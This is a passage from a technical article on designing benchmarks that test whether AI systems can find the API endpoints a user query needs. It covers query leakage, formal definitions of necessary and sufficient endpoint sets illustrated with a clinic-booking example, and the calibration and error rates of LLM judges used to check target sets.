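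Pesl and colleagues describe the filter as a way to prevent ambiguity between queries, but it doesn't make any single query unambiguous. The clinic's query has two correct answers, one with F and one without, no matter how much it differs from the other nine queries in its sector.

The filter can also remove useful items. "Text Ana Ruiz the time of her appointment" and "Email Ana Ruiz the time of her appointment" are nearly the same sentence but need different endpoints, M and E. Such a pair would show whether a system can tell similar endpoints apart, but a filter that compares only the wording of queries is likely to discard one of the two. A better rule would reject a query only if both its wording and its target set were close to those of an earlier item.

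### How a query can give away its endpoints

In SOCBench-D and ToolBench, the model that writes the query is given the documentation and can easily repeat its wording. Repeated wording makes the search easier, particularly for embedding-based systems. The search systems that Pesl and colleagues tested create an embedding for each endpoint, often from its description or a summary, and return the 5, 10 or 20 endpoints whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A query that borrows words from an endpoint's description tends to have an embedding close to that endpoint's, so the system gets credit for finding an endpoint whose description was more or less included in the query.

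Here is a version of the clinic query that leaks the wording of the specification:

> Find the patient Ana Ruiz, list the doctors whose specialty is cardiology, list each doctor's free slots for next week, book the earliest slot for the patient and send her a text message with the time.

And here is one that hardly does:

> Get Ana Ruiz in with a heart specialist as early as possible next week and text her when to come.

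| Endpoint | Its description | Leaking version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Finds patients by name | "Find the patient" | No mention |
| D | Lists doctors and their specialties | "list the doctors whose specialty" | "specialist" |
| S | Lists the free slots of one doctor | "list each doctor's free slots" | No mention |
| A | Books a slot for a patient | "book the earliest slot for the patient" | "Get … in with" |
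| M | Sends a text message | "send her a text message" | "text her" |

The leaking version also lists the steps in order, so the system doesn't have to work out that it needs a patient number before it can book. To answer the other version, the system has to infer P and S from the goal and connect a heart specialist with cardiology.

Forbidding the model to name endpoints isn't enough to prevent leaks. ToolBench's instructions tell ChatGPT to state the user's needs and not to ask which API to use. Yet one expert-written example suggests first retrieving the "available figlet styles", and the target set contains endpoints called "figlet" and "list figlet styles". Figlet is a program that draws large letters from ordinary characters, and few people who want such letters would know its name.

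SOCBench-D's revisions may make the problem worse. If the checking model marks a target endpoint as unnecessary for a query, the simplest correction is to mention in the query what that endpoint does. Pesl and colleagues say this process aligns each query precisely with its endpoints, and acknowledge that RestBench's human-written queries can be much vaguer.

Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. When the Discovery Agent could see all the endpoints, it found 87% of the targets on SOCBench-D and a notably smaller share on RestBench. Pesl and colleagues suggest that this is because RestBench has more endpoints to choose from, and more similar ones. But each of RestBench's two services is about as large as a SOCBench-D sector, so if the agent searched each service separately, the number of endpoints can't explain much of the difference. The similarity of the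 endpoints and the vagueness of the queries could each explain it, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Making queries vaguer

After a task passes MCP-Bench's filter, a model rewrites it as a conversational request that states the goal but omits tool names and the order of steps. If the task needs exact inputs, as in a scientific calculation, the request keeps all the numbers. The tested system gets only the rewritten request, while the judge also gets the original task.

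In the rewritten melanoma task, the user explains the project, admits to being stuck and asks for help in ordinary language. But the query still mentions ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, and the US drug regulator's database, which point towards particular tools. The rewriting hides the number of different things the user wants less well than it hides which tools to use, because the query still contains six separate requests, though they all serve the same project.

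Elder and colleagues keep the problem out of their queries by using questions that people wrote for another purpose. A builder without such a source could divide the work between two models. One would see the endpoints and write a short statement of what the user wants to achieve, and the other would turn this statement into a query without seeing the specification. The first model could still pass on some of the documentation's wording, which a builder can check by searching for the endpoints using only the number of words they share with each query. If this search finds nearly as many targets as a good embedding model does, the queries probably repeat the documentation. Testing the same systems on original and rewritten queries, with the same target sets, would show how much of each score depends on the wording.

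However, rewriting a query can change which endpoints it needs. If the clinic's query ended with "let her know when to come" instead of "text her when to come", it would sound just as natural, but an email would also satisfy it and M would no longer be the only correct choice. The leaking version instead excludes the shorter route through F, because it explicitly asks for a list of doctors, which F doesn't provide. MCP-Bench's automatic filter scores a task's solvability before the rewriting, so the score applies to a different text from the one the tested system receives. A builder who needs exact target sets has to check them against the final wording.

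## What it means for an endpoint to be necessary

Whether an endpoint is necessary depends on which other endpoints a system may use. For the clinic's query, S is necessary if the system may use only the five target endpoints, but not if it may also use F, which can replace D and S. A builder therefore has to decide which endpoints are available before asking anyone to check whether each one is necessary.

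### Sufficient sets and pools

A set of endpoints is sufficient for a query if a system could fulfil the query by calling only those endpoints, each any number of times. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026), which proposes showing an agent only the tools it needs next, defines when a chain of calls works. Each tool's required inputs must be available at the start or come from an earlier tool, and the values and effects accumulated by the end must include the goal. In the clinic, {A, M} is not sufficient because A needs a patient number and a slot number, M needs a phone number, and the query supplies only a name.

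A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one of its endpoints makes it insufficient. A minimal set isn't always the smallest. {P, D, S, A, M} is minimal with five endpoints, although {P, F, A, M} does the same job with four. *MRBench* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can tell which robot arms a task needs, is stricter and accepts only the smallest teams that can do it. Under that rule, {P, F, A, M} would be the only correct answer to the clinic's query.

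An endpoint is necessary relative to a pool if the pool is sufficient but would not be without that endpoint. It is indispensable if it is necessary relative to the whole catalogue, meaning that the catalogue contains no substitute for it.

In robotics, the number of arms a task needs can depend on what else is in the pool. Chen and colleagues describe a task that needs three arms in its standard setting. The same goal needs only two if one arm is swapped for a model with a longer reach, or if a chute can take over an arm's job. They also point out that a successful run proves only that a team is sufficient, since some of its members may have been superfluous.

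### Necessary endpoints are the ones that every solution shares

The two ideas are connected if adding endpoints never makes a query unsolvable. This is a safe assumption because a system can ignore the extra endpoints, although its performance can still fall as the number of tools grows.

Let U be a sufficient pool. The endpoints that are necessary relative to U are then exactly those that belong to every minimal sufficient set inside U. If K₁, K₂, …, Kₘ are those minimal sufficient sets, then

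necessary endpoints of U = K₁ ∩ K₂ ∩ … ∩ Kₘ

The proof has two halves.

1. Suppose that e is necessary relative to U, but some minimal sufficient set K inside U doesn't contain it. Then K lies entirely within the rest of U. Since adding endpoints to K can't make the query unsolvable, the rest of U is sufficient, which contradicts the necessity of e. So e belongs to every minimal sufficient set.
2. Suppose that e is not necessary relative to U. Then the rest of U is sufficient. Remove endpoints from it one at a time, as long as what remains is sufficient. The process ends with a minimal sufficient set that doesn't contain e, so e is not in the intersection.

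Adding endpoints to the pool can therefore make a necessary endpoint unnecessary, but not the reverse, because all the old minimal sufficient sets remain and new ones may appear.

Rough set theory, a method for simplifying tables of data, has the same structure. A reduct is a minimal set of columns that still determines the outcome, and the core is the set of indispensable columns. *A Framework for Intelligent Medical Diagnosis using Rough Set* (2013) states that the core is the intersection of all reducts. *Recovering the Reduct Family and the Core from Random Samples* (2026) adds that the core may be empty even when no reduct is. The simplest case is a pair of duplicates. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026), a mathematical paper on unnecessary complexity, includes this case, with {1} and {2} as minimal sufficient sets that share no elements. Similarly, if a catalogue had two identical endpoints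 for sending texts, neither would be necessary for a query that only involved sending a text, although one of them would have to be called.

### The clinic's query has two correct answers

The clinic's catalogue contains two minimal sufficient sets for the original query, {P, D, S, A, M} and {P, F, A, M}. Their intersection is {P, A, M}.

| Endpoint | Relative to the target set | Relative to the whole catalogue |
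|---|---|---|
| P, finds patients | Necessary | Indispensable |
| D, lists doctors | Necessary | Unnecessary, because of F |
| S, lists one doctor's slots | Necessary | Unnecessary, because of F |
| F, lists slots in a specialty | Not in the pool | Unnecessary, because of D and S |
| A, books a slot | Necessary | Indispensable |
| M, sends a text | Necessary | Indispensable |
| E, sends an email | Not in the pool | Unnecessary |
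| I, lists invoices | Not in the pool | Unnecessary |

One checker could therefore find all five targets necessary and another only three, and both could be correct because they used different pools. If a benchmark reports that every endpoint is necessary without naming the pool, readers can't tell whether other correct answers exist.

The indispensable endpoints can't serve as the answer key by themselves, because a system with only P, A and M couldn't get a slot number. A builder can record both minimal sufficient sets and accept either, or change the item until only one remains, for example by removing F from the catalogue. Removing F also makes the search easier, because F is the endpoint a system is most likely to confuse with S.

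### How a check of single endpoints can pass a bad item

If the query is changed to "Book Ana Ruiz the earliest cardiology appointment next week and let her know the time", the target set {P, D, S, A} is wrong because none of the four endpoints can notify anyone. A model asked to write a query for these endpoints might well add "and let her know the time" because it sounds natural.

Suppose the checker first looks for other endpoints that might be relevant, finds M and E, and adds them to the pool, which is now {P, D, S, A, M, E}. It then checks what would happen without each endpoint in turn.

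| Endpoint taken away | Can the rest fulfil the query? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P | No, the patient number is missing | Necessary |
| D | No, nothing identifies the cardiologists | Necessary |
| S | No, the slot number is missing | Necessary |
| A | No, nothing can book the slot | Necessary |
| M | Yes, by email | Unnecessary |
| E | Yes, by text | Unnecessary |

The necessary endpoints are {P, D, S, A}, which is exactly the target set, so the item passes. Every verdict in the table is correct. The pool contains two minimal sufficient sets, one with M and one with E, so their intersection contains neither.

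This failure follows from the definitions, and Pesl and colleagues do not report it. It matters for SOCBench-D because their check also tests endpoints individually within a pool of this kind. In practice, a judging model might label both M and E necessary because the patient has to be told the time somehow. It would then reject the item, but only because it had departed from the definition.

A larger pool doesn't solve the problem. With the whole catalogue as the pool, F makes D and S unnecessary as well, and the check returns {P, A}. The check would then reject the target set {P, D, S, A} but accept {P, A}, even though P and A alone can't find a slot or notify the patient.

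The remedy is a separate test for sufficiency, in which the checker decides whether the target endpoints alone could fulfil the query. Here they couldn't, so the builder would either add an endpoint that sends notifications or delete the clause.

The same test also prevents the opposite error, which is to count unneeded endpoints as necessary. Suppose the original query, which asks for a text, is paired with the pool {P, D, S, A, I}. The pool can't send a text, so the query remains unsolvable whichever endpoint the checker removes. A checker who considers only whether the remaining endpoints can fulfil the query will conclude that all five are necessary, including the list of invoices. This can't happen if the target set is sufficient, because every pool that contains it is also sufficient.

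Sufficiency also makes the necessity check more informative. Suppose the check returns the target set T, and T is sufficient. By the intersection result, every minimal sufficient set in the pool contains T. A minimal sufficient set can't contain a smaller sufficient set, so T is the only minimal sufficient set in the pool.

| Tests that the target set passes | What follows |
|---|---|
| It is sufficient | A system can fulfil the query with it, though some endpoints may be superfluous |
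| It is sufficient, and each endpoint is necessary relative to it | It is a minimal sufficient set, but others may exist |
| It is sufficient, and each endpoint is indispensable | It is the only minimal sufficient set in the catalogue |

Only an item that passes the tests in the last row has a single correct answer.

### Keeping one substitute and rejecting the others

Some builders deal with substitutes by choosing one. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond APIs*, do this in PhysTool-Bench, a test of physical tools. The tested model sees a picture of a scene, such as a workshop, and has to name the tools that a task requires, in order. An average scene has 8.6 tools, of which 3.1 are targets. Gemini-3.1-Pro refined the target sets according to three rules:

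- A tool is required only if removing it would make the task physically fail, or would violate safety or professional standards. Tools that are merely convenient don't qualify.
- If several tools meet the same requirement, only the most suitable one is a target, and the others count as wrong answers.
- Tools for stages of the work that the scene shows as finished are not targets.

The removal rule is similar to necessity relative to a pool, but its standard for success is stricter. One task is to move a shipment of boxes to a storage room. A utility cart could do it, but the correct answer in the key is a hand truck, not the cart, because with the cart someone would have to unstack and reload every box. Under the definition of sufficiency above, the cart would be a substitute. An API can also have stricter standards, such as a rule that staff confirm a patient's date of birth before booking.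 A tested system can follow such a rule only if the query or the specification mentions it.

The rule about overlapping tools avoids the mistake in the clinic's second query. The removal rule alone would make both a telescope and binoculars unnecessary for watching something far away, just as it makes both M and E unnecessary for notifying Ana Ruiz. Keeping one of the two makes the set sufficient again. But a system that picks the other gets no credit, even if its choice would have completed the task.

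It is hard to tell how often that happens. A member of the team answered 100 of the queries. On the tasks this person knew best, 75% of the answers matched both the target set and its order exactly, compared with 38% across all tasks. Ma and colleagues take the 75% as a sign that the queries have well-defined answers. But with only one annotator, the other 25% could be human errors or reasonable alternatives.

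Accepting any minimal solution is fairer, and Chen and colleagues do this with teams of equal size. This is possible because a program calculates what each arm can reach, then searches for the smallest team that works. An API specification rarely allows such a calculation, so a test builder has to rely on a person or a model to spot the alternatives. Models may be weakest at this. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the strongest earlier planning method that Chen and colleagues tested chose the right team in 96.9% of scenes in the standard setting, but in only 59.4% when a passive object could replace an arm. Their own method reached 66.7% in those scenes.

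### Logins and identifiers

Whether an endpoint is necessary can depend on what a system has at the start, which the definitions leave open. Suppose the clinic added a login endpoint, L, which exchanges a password for an access token, and all the other endpoints required the token. If the system started without a token, L would belong to every minimal sufficient set for every query, so a builder who draws endpoints at random would have to add L each time. A system could also get one target right on every query by always returning L. With five other targets, this would give it a recall of one in six without reading the query.

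If the application adds the credentials itself, as it does in Bandlamudi and colleagues' tools, the token is available from the start and no ordinary query needs L. The simplest solution is to leave login endpoints out of the catalogue and tell the system being tested that it is already logged in.

Whether an endpoint is necessary can also depend on which identifiers the query gives. P is necessary for the original query because the clinic's other endpoints can't turn a name into a patient number. If the query gave the patient number, P would still be necessary to get the phone number that M needs. If the query gave both numbers, P would be unnecessary. A judge can easily overlook these details.

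In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools to make tasks impossible. Annotators examined 283 of the tasks and found that 15 were not clearly impossible. In two of these, the request already contained the information that the removed tool would have supplied, so the task did not need the tool. For example, one removed tool looked up a customer's ID from an email address, but the request already included the ID.

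The starting point is less clear in a conversation, because the system can ask the user for information. If the user is a receptionist, for example, they could read out Ana Ruiz's phone number from a screen, which would make them a substitute for P. For a benchmark with single requests, a workable rule is that the system starts with what the query contains and can't ask for more.

*PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark for long plans with many tools, makes calls necessary by keeping the required values in a hidden database. The values are not in the query, and a model can't infer them. Tools that represent actions also return new values, such as a confirmation token, which later tools may require. A system therefore has to make some call to get each value, but it may not have to call a particular endpoint, because two endpoints could return the same value, as S and F do with slot numbers.

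### Optional confirmation reads

A careful system might look up an appointment after booking it to check that the booking went through. If the clinic had an endpoint for this lookup, the endpoint would not be necessary, since the appointment would exist without it. It would become necessary if the query asked for confirmation, or if A only acknowledged the request and reported the result elsewhere. The checker therefore has to read A's response schema as well as its description.

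Traces are poor evidence that a read is necessary, because systems can make reads for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) had a model open a simulated door with one of several keys. The model could inspect a key first, but the inspection only repeated information the model already had. The model inspected a key in 14 of 48 sessions that began with the task. In another 48 sessions, a short exchange about penguins came first, and the model never inspected a key. It opened the door in every session. In a separate experiment, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was at the top of the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was at the top.

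These results come from one model, deepseek-flash, and a family of simple tasks, but they are enough to show that a call can appear in a successful trace without being necessary. Confirmation reads may still be useful, and Yin doesn't estimate their value when they could reveal missing facts, correct outdated ones or prevent a serious mistake. A builder who doesn't want to decide whether such endpoints are necessary can mark them as optional, so that a system neither gains nor loses marks for returning them.

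### Facts a model may know without a call

Some queries need no endpoint because the model already knows the answer. TMDB has endpoints for finding a film's director, but many models can name the director of *Titanic* without them. For such a model, the empty set of endpoints is sufficient, so it is the only minimal sufficient set and no endpoint is necessary.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines necessity separately for each model. A tool is necessary for a model on a given question if the model answers wrongly at least once in N runs without tools. The experiments used ten runs per question and four open models of three to eight billion parameters. The questions were 4,000 arithmetic problems, with a calculator as the tool, and 817 factual questions from the dataset TruthfulQA, with a search tool.

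By this definition, Qwen3-8B needed the calculator for 14.4% of the arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52.1%. The share also rises with the number of runs. On average, the models needed the search tool for 22.5% of the factual questions with five runs, 28.2% with ten and 31.4% with fifteen. This increase follows from the definition. If a model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, its chance of being right in all ten independent runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the tool would count as necessary about 40% of the time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a simpler rule, under which a tool is necessary if the model fails without it. With a single attempt, the same question would count as needing a tool only 5% of the time.

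Whether a model calls a tool is not a reliable sign of whether it needs the tool. When Cheng, Fan and colleagues gave models the tools, the models' decisions about whether to call them disagreed with the measured need in 26.5 to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8% of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B used the calculator unnecessarily in 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it but didn't use it in 39.0%.

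Asking the models directly whether a tool was necessary, before they answered, also worked badly. The correlation between their replies and the measured need never exceeded 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for all 817 factual questions. These models were small, and judging one's own knowledge is a different task from judging whether a request needs an endpoint, but the result is still a reason to test a judge before relying on it.

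Necessity also differs from usefulness. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) measures both by comparing a model's results without a tool to its results when it always uses one. Tool calls often helped when the model did poorly alone, but could make its answers worse when it already did well.

Definitions that depend on the model suit tests of whether a system calls tools at the right moment, but they don't work with a fixed answer key, because each model would need its own target sets and a new version could make them obsolete. For a test of finding endpoints, it is better to define sufficiency by the information and actions the API has to provide, regardless of what the model knows.

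The model's own knowledge is harder to ignore when a test scores completed tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues examined 100 correct answers that models gave although the required tools were missing. In 91 of them, the model had answered directly without calling any required tool. The researchers suspect that some models had memorized the public benchmarks the tasks came from. *ToolMATH* (2026) compared results with the intended tools to results with only distracting ones. The difference was often smaller on its main set of math problems than on a harder set, which suggests that models could solve many of the main problems by reasoning or with other tools.

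A model usually can't answer a query without the endpoint if the answer depends on private or changing data. No model knows Ana Ruiz's phone number or next week's free slots, and the data behind SOCBench-D's invented services doesn't exist. Calculations are an exception. If an invented bank has an endpoint that calculates loan repayments, and the query gives the amount, interest rate and term, a model can calculate the repayments itself. Endpoints that change something are the safest targets in this respect, because a model can't book an appointment or send a text using knowledge alone.

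## Checking necessity with a judging model

People can work out which endpoints a query needs, but 550 queries with about five targets each require roughly 2,750 labels. Many builders therefore use a judge, a language model that classifies each endpoint as necessary or not, so the accuracy of the target sets depends on how often the judge is wrong.

### SOCBench-D's check and revision loop

In SOCBench-D, the check is part of writing the query. Once a model has written a query for a target set, the program of Pesl and colleagues goes through these steps:

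1. It gives a model the sector's OpenAPI files, the query and the target set, and asks for any further endpoints that the query needs.
2. It adds these endpoints to the target set to form a pool.
3. For each endpoint in the pool, it asks a judge whether the query needs that endpoint. The judge sees the OpenAPI files, the query and the whole pool, so it can consider how the endpoints depend on each other. It answers "Yes" or "No".
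4. It compares the endpoints that got a "Yes" with the target set. If the two sets are equal, the query passes.
5. If they differ, it sends the writing model the target set, the additional endpoints (those with a "Yes" that are not targets) and the absent ones (targets with a "No"). The model rewrites the query, and the program returns to step 1.

Suppose the clinic's target set is {P, D, S, A, M}, and the first draft is "Book Ana Ruiz the earliest cardiology appointment next week and email her the time". In step 1, the model lists E and, by mistake, I.

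| Endpoint | Target? | Judge's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, D, S, A | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| M, sends a text | Yes | No | Absent |
| E, sends an email | No | Yes | Additional |
| I, lists invoices | No | No | Agreement |

The program reports M as absent and E as additional, and the model can repair the query by changing "email" to "text".

The loop changes only the query, never the target set. In their benchmark of physical tools, Ma and colleagues instead keep the query and correct the target set. Their judge gets a shuffled list of all the tools in a scene, so the order doesn't reveal which ones are targets, and it can move tools into or out of the target set. The target sets started with one to three tools, and the average rose from 2.1 to 3.1 in the finished sets. Since no other step adds tools to the target set, the judge must have added about one per query. Either many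 of the original sets were insufficient or the judge added tools too freely, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. Because the query's wording doesn't change, this method avoids the leaks that SOCBench-D's rewrites can cause.

Pesl and colleagues ask about one endpoint at a time because step 1 can produce many unrelated endpoints, and judging them all at once might confuse a model. This is plausible, but they don't compare the two approaches. Asking about each endpoint separately also can't replace the sufficiency test from the previous section. Step 1 comes close to such a test, but the program uses the answer only to add endpoints to the pool.

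### Which endpoints enter the pool

The pseudocode that Pesl and colleagues published doesn't match their description of step 2. In the description, the pool consists of the target set and the further endpoints from step 1. Line 54 of the pseudocode creates the list of further endpoints, but the list never appears again. Line 55 instead joins the target set with "q.endpoints", which the pseudocode doesn't define. It is probably the solution that the writing model returns with its query, because the template for writing a query is labelled "create query solution endpoints pair".

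If that model returns the endpoints it was given, the pool is just the target set. The judge could then find an unnecessary target but not a missing endpoint, because it would check only the targets. For example, a query to have the clinic text and email Ana Ruiz would pass with the target set {P, D, S, A, M}, although it also needs E.

Line 55 may be a slip in the article. The released code would show whether it is, and is worth checking for anyone who relies on the target sets. The wording of the necessity prompt is also worth checking, because the article doesn't print it. The judge sees both the pool and the OpenAPI files for the entire sector, so a question like "Is this endpoint required?" has two meanings, and the right answer for D and S depends on which meaning the judge uses.

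Pesl and colleagues don't name the models that wrote and judged the queries, and they report no human check of the labels. They write that the procedure ensures "with high probability" that the target endpoints alone can fulfil the query, but they don't estimate this probability.

### What the check costs

With five targets and two further endpoints, each attempt takes nine model calls: one to write the query, one to list further endpoints and seven for the verdicts. A query that passes on its third attempt takes 27 calls. If all 550 queries had pools of this size and passed on the first attempt, the total would be 4,950 calls.

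The calls are long because each one includes the sector's OpenAPI files. Pesl and colleagues measured an average of about 155 tokens for the text of one endpoint (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). At that average, a sector's 50 endpoints take up about 7,800 tokens. The nine calls for each query then include about 70,000 tokens of endpoint text, and 550 queries include about 38 million.

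The cost rises quickly with real specifications. Stripe's API has nearly twelve times as many endpoints as a SOCBench-D sector, and real descriptions are usually longer. A builder could save money by showing the judge only the pool and the endpoints most similar to it, but might then miss a substitute elsewhere in the catalogue. Asking for all seven verdicts in one call would cut the nine calls to three, but would risk the confusion that Pesl and colleagues wanted to avoid.

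### How errors add up

If a judge gives the right verdict with probability p and its errors are independent, the probability that all n verdicts are right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per verdict | 5 verdicts all right | 7 verdicts all right | 10 verdicts all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 48% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 70% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 93% | 90% |

If its errors are independent, a judge that is right 95% of the time gets all seven verdicts right for only about 70% of queries. The errors probably aren't independent, because a judge that misreads a query is likely to make several errors on it. However the errors are related, the figure lies between 65% (1 − 7 × 0.05), if no query has more than one error, and 95%, if the errors always occur together.

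If the judge makes an error on a good query, the query usually fails and another attempt is needed. Errors on bad queries are worse because they can put a wrong target set into the benchmark. Suppose a query doesn't need one of its five targets. It passes if the judge wrongly answers "Yes" for that target and answers correctly for the other six endpoints. With 95% accuracy and independent errors, the probability of passing is 0.05 × 0.95⁶, or 3.7%.

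Repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad query will pass. If a bad query passes 10% of the time, and every rewrite is still bad, the probability that at least one passes in three attempts is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. In ten attempts it is 65%. Pesl and colleagues don't mention a limit on the number of rewrites.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 70 of 100 queries are good and pass 70% of the time, while the other 30 are bad and pass 10% of the time. After one attempt, 49 good queries and 3 bad ones have passed, so about 6% of the accepted queries are bad. If the rewrites change nothing, about 68 good and 8 bad queries have passed after three attempts, and the bad share rises to about 11%. Real rewrites do repair some queries, so the effect should be smaller. A builder should still limit the number of attempts and record how many each query took, in order to check the queries that took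 the most by hand first.

### What GPT-3.5 missed

Iskander, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Matters*, measured how well a judge finds errors of this kind. They used two training sets for tool use, ToolBench and the simpler ToolAlpaca, whose items need at most two calls. Their judge was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The study is still useful because it measures each kind of error separately.

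Each item consists of an instruction and a sequence of API calls, and the researchers defined six criteria for it:

- Specificity: the instruction contains all the details that the task requires.
- Coherence: its requests belong together and come in a sensible order.
- Solvability: the available tools can handle the requests.
- Parameter alignment: the argument values in the calls come from the instruction.
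- Sufficiency: the calls cover everything that the instruction asks for.
- Minimality: the sequence has no unnecessary or redundant calls.

Sufficiency and minimality roughly match the two properties of a good target set, although minimality here applies to calls, not endpoints. The researchers labelled 50 items from each dataset by hand and compared the judge's answers with their labels. Precision is the share of the judge's error reports that were correct, and recall is the share of faulty items that the judge reported.

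| Criterion | ToolBench: precision | ToolBench: recall | ToolAlpaca: precision | ToolAlpaca: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvability | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Minimality | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

When the judge flagged an unnecessary call, it was nearly always right, but it missed about four in ten of the items that had one. The published figures are consistent with 30 faulty items in the ToolBench sample, of which the judge found 19, with one false alarm. For ToolAlpaca, they are consistent with 14 faulty items, of which it found 8, again with one false alarm. With so few items, the judge's true recall on ToolBench, measured at 0.63, could easily be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.78. A benchmark builder would prefer more false alarms and fewer missed errors, because a false alarm only means rewriting an item, while a missed error ends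 up in the answer key.

The researchers then ran the judge on the full training sets, where it flagged minimality errors in 45.1% of ToolBench's items and 15.9% of ToolAlpaca's. These figures are probably too low, because the judge missed many errors in the samples. If its precision and recall were the same on the full sets as on the samples, the true share would be the flagged share × precision ÷ recall, or about 68% for ToolBench and 25% for ToolAlpaca.

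The labels are also uncertain. Iskander and colleagues did the labelling, starting with 20 items that they all labelled and discussed. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.67 for specificity, 0.51 for coherence and 0.41 for solvability. They report no kappa for minimality, so we can't tell how many of the judge's apparent errors were cases on which people would also disagree.

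When the researchers asked the judge directly whether each instruction was specific enough, it found 36% of the faulty ones in ToolBench, compared with 84% when they had it extract each required value from the instruction and mark the missing ones. For minimality, they asked directly about the whole sequence. A builder could try a similar change for necessity by having the judge write a plan without the endpoint in question. A program could then check that the plan uses only the remaining endpoints and that every required input has a source.

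Even this weak judge improved training data. A small model trained on 10,000 ToolBench items in which the judge reported no errors passed 52% of test tasks, compared with 35% after training on 10,000 random items. A filter for training data can miss some errors, because a model can learn from imperfect examples. In a benchmark, though, every wrong target set lowers the score of a system that gives the right answer.

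### StableToolBench's filter for solvable queries

GPT-3.5 also gave inconsistent verdicts. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated ToolBench's evaluation, in which a version of GPT-3.5 judges whether each task is solvable. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the model classified between 116 and 168 of them as solvable.

The researchers replaced these changing verdicts with a fixed list of solvable tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each judged all 1,100 test tasks, and 765 passed. The pass rate was 79% for tasks that involve a single service and 58% for tasks that combine several. This fits the earlier finding that ToolBench often combines services with no common purpose.

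Iskander and colleagues had five human annotators examine 674 of the same 1,100 tasks. The annotators found 32.7% unsolvable, close to the 30.5% of the full set that the three models rejected. The similar rates are encouraging, but they don't show that the annotators and the models rejected the same tasks.

Guo and colleagues write that "more than two models" had to accept a task, which means all three, though they may have meant at least two. If each model accepts 90% of solvable tasks and 20% of unsolvable ones, and their errors are independent, requiring all three to accept keeps about 73% of solvable tasks and 1% of unsolvable ones. Requiring at least two keeps about 97% of solvable tasks and 10% of unsolvable ones.

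| Rule | Solvable tasks kept | Unsolvable tasks kept |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides | 90% | 20% |
| At least two of three agree | 97% | 10% |
| All three agree | 73% | 1% |

Requiring all three models to agree suits a builder who can easily replace the good queries that this rule discards. But the rule removes more of the difficult queries, on which models are more likely to disagree, and so makes the benchmark easier.

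The filter tests only for solvability, so superfluous endpoints can remain in the target sets.

### Evidence on newer judges

Current models are far better than GPT-3.5, but published figures rarely show separately how well they judge whether an endpoint is necessary. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of models that judge tool calling, criticises earlier benchmarks for reporting their judges' reliability as one overall figure from a small sample, such as ToolBench's 87.1% agreement with people. It breaks down its own 321,648 evaluations by factors such as difficulty.

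*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) comes closer to the question. It trains models that answer questions about images using tools, and uses a judge to decide, among other things, whether tool use was necessary. In a check of 100 cases, annotators who knew neither the model nor the judge's verdict agreed with the judge on 98% of cases from one system and 96% from another. This is a good result, but it doesn't include a separate figure for necessity. The examples given for the three disagreements, such as whether "contemporary" means the same as "modern", are about the answers and not the tool calls. Three errors in 100 are also compatible with a true error rate between 1.0% and 8.5%.

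People can disagree considerably about which calls are unneeded. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, two people compared 23 pairs of attempts that differed only in their tool calls. They agreed on 78.3% of these pairs, with a kappa of 0.66, and on all of another 17 pairs that differed in the number of conversational turns. One reason is that an extra call may protect the user's goal or just waste effort, as with the confirmation reads in the previous section. If two people can't agree on whether an endpoint is necessary, a judging model's verdict on it means little, and defining "necessary" more clearly will help more than using a better model.

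### Wording the question

A judging model needs a definition of necessity in its prompt. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of agents that learn to call tools for the wrong reasons, provides a useful example. Its judge, GPT-5 Nano, assesses one call at a time. The prompt defines a call as necessary only if "a competent model cannot answer the question correctly" without the tool. This definition excludes calls made for convenience, such as double-checking, and the judge must ignore whether the input looks reasonable.

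That definition depends on what a competent model can do alone, so it needs changing for a benchmark with a fixed answer key. For the clinic's D, the prompt might be:

> A system may call only the endpoints in the pool below, any number of times. It starts with the information in the query and is already logged in. It can't ask the user for anything else or use private data it has not retrieved. Suppose GET /doctors stops working. Can the system still fulfill every part of the query? Describe how, or name the first step that fails. Then answer "can" or "cannot".

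An answer of "cannot" means that D is necessary relative to the pool, provided that the whole pool is sufficient. The prompt should include full specifications only for the endpoints in the pool, because if it included F's, the judge might count F as available. The sufficiency question uses the target set as the pool and treats every endpoint as working. It adds one call per attempt, or ten in total for the example with seven endpoints.

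### Calibrating a judge

A builder should measure a judge's errors on items with known answers before relying on it. The following procedure takes two people and perhaps a few days.

1. Choose a judge that did not write the queries, preferably from another developer. A model that misunderstood an endpoint when writing a query is likely to misunderstand it in the same way when judging.
2. Draw a random sample of drafts before the judge has filtered them. A sample of accepted queries would contain too few errors, and none of the good queries that the judge rejected.
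3. Plant surplus endpoints. For example, take 40 queries, each with four endpoints that it needs, and add one that it doesn't. This gives 200 verdicts, 40 of them on surplus endpoints.
4. Have two people label all 200 independently. They should see the endpoints in random order, without knowing which ones are targets, which ones are planted or what the judge decided.
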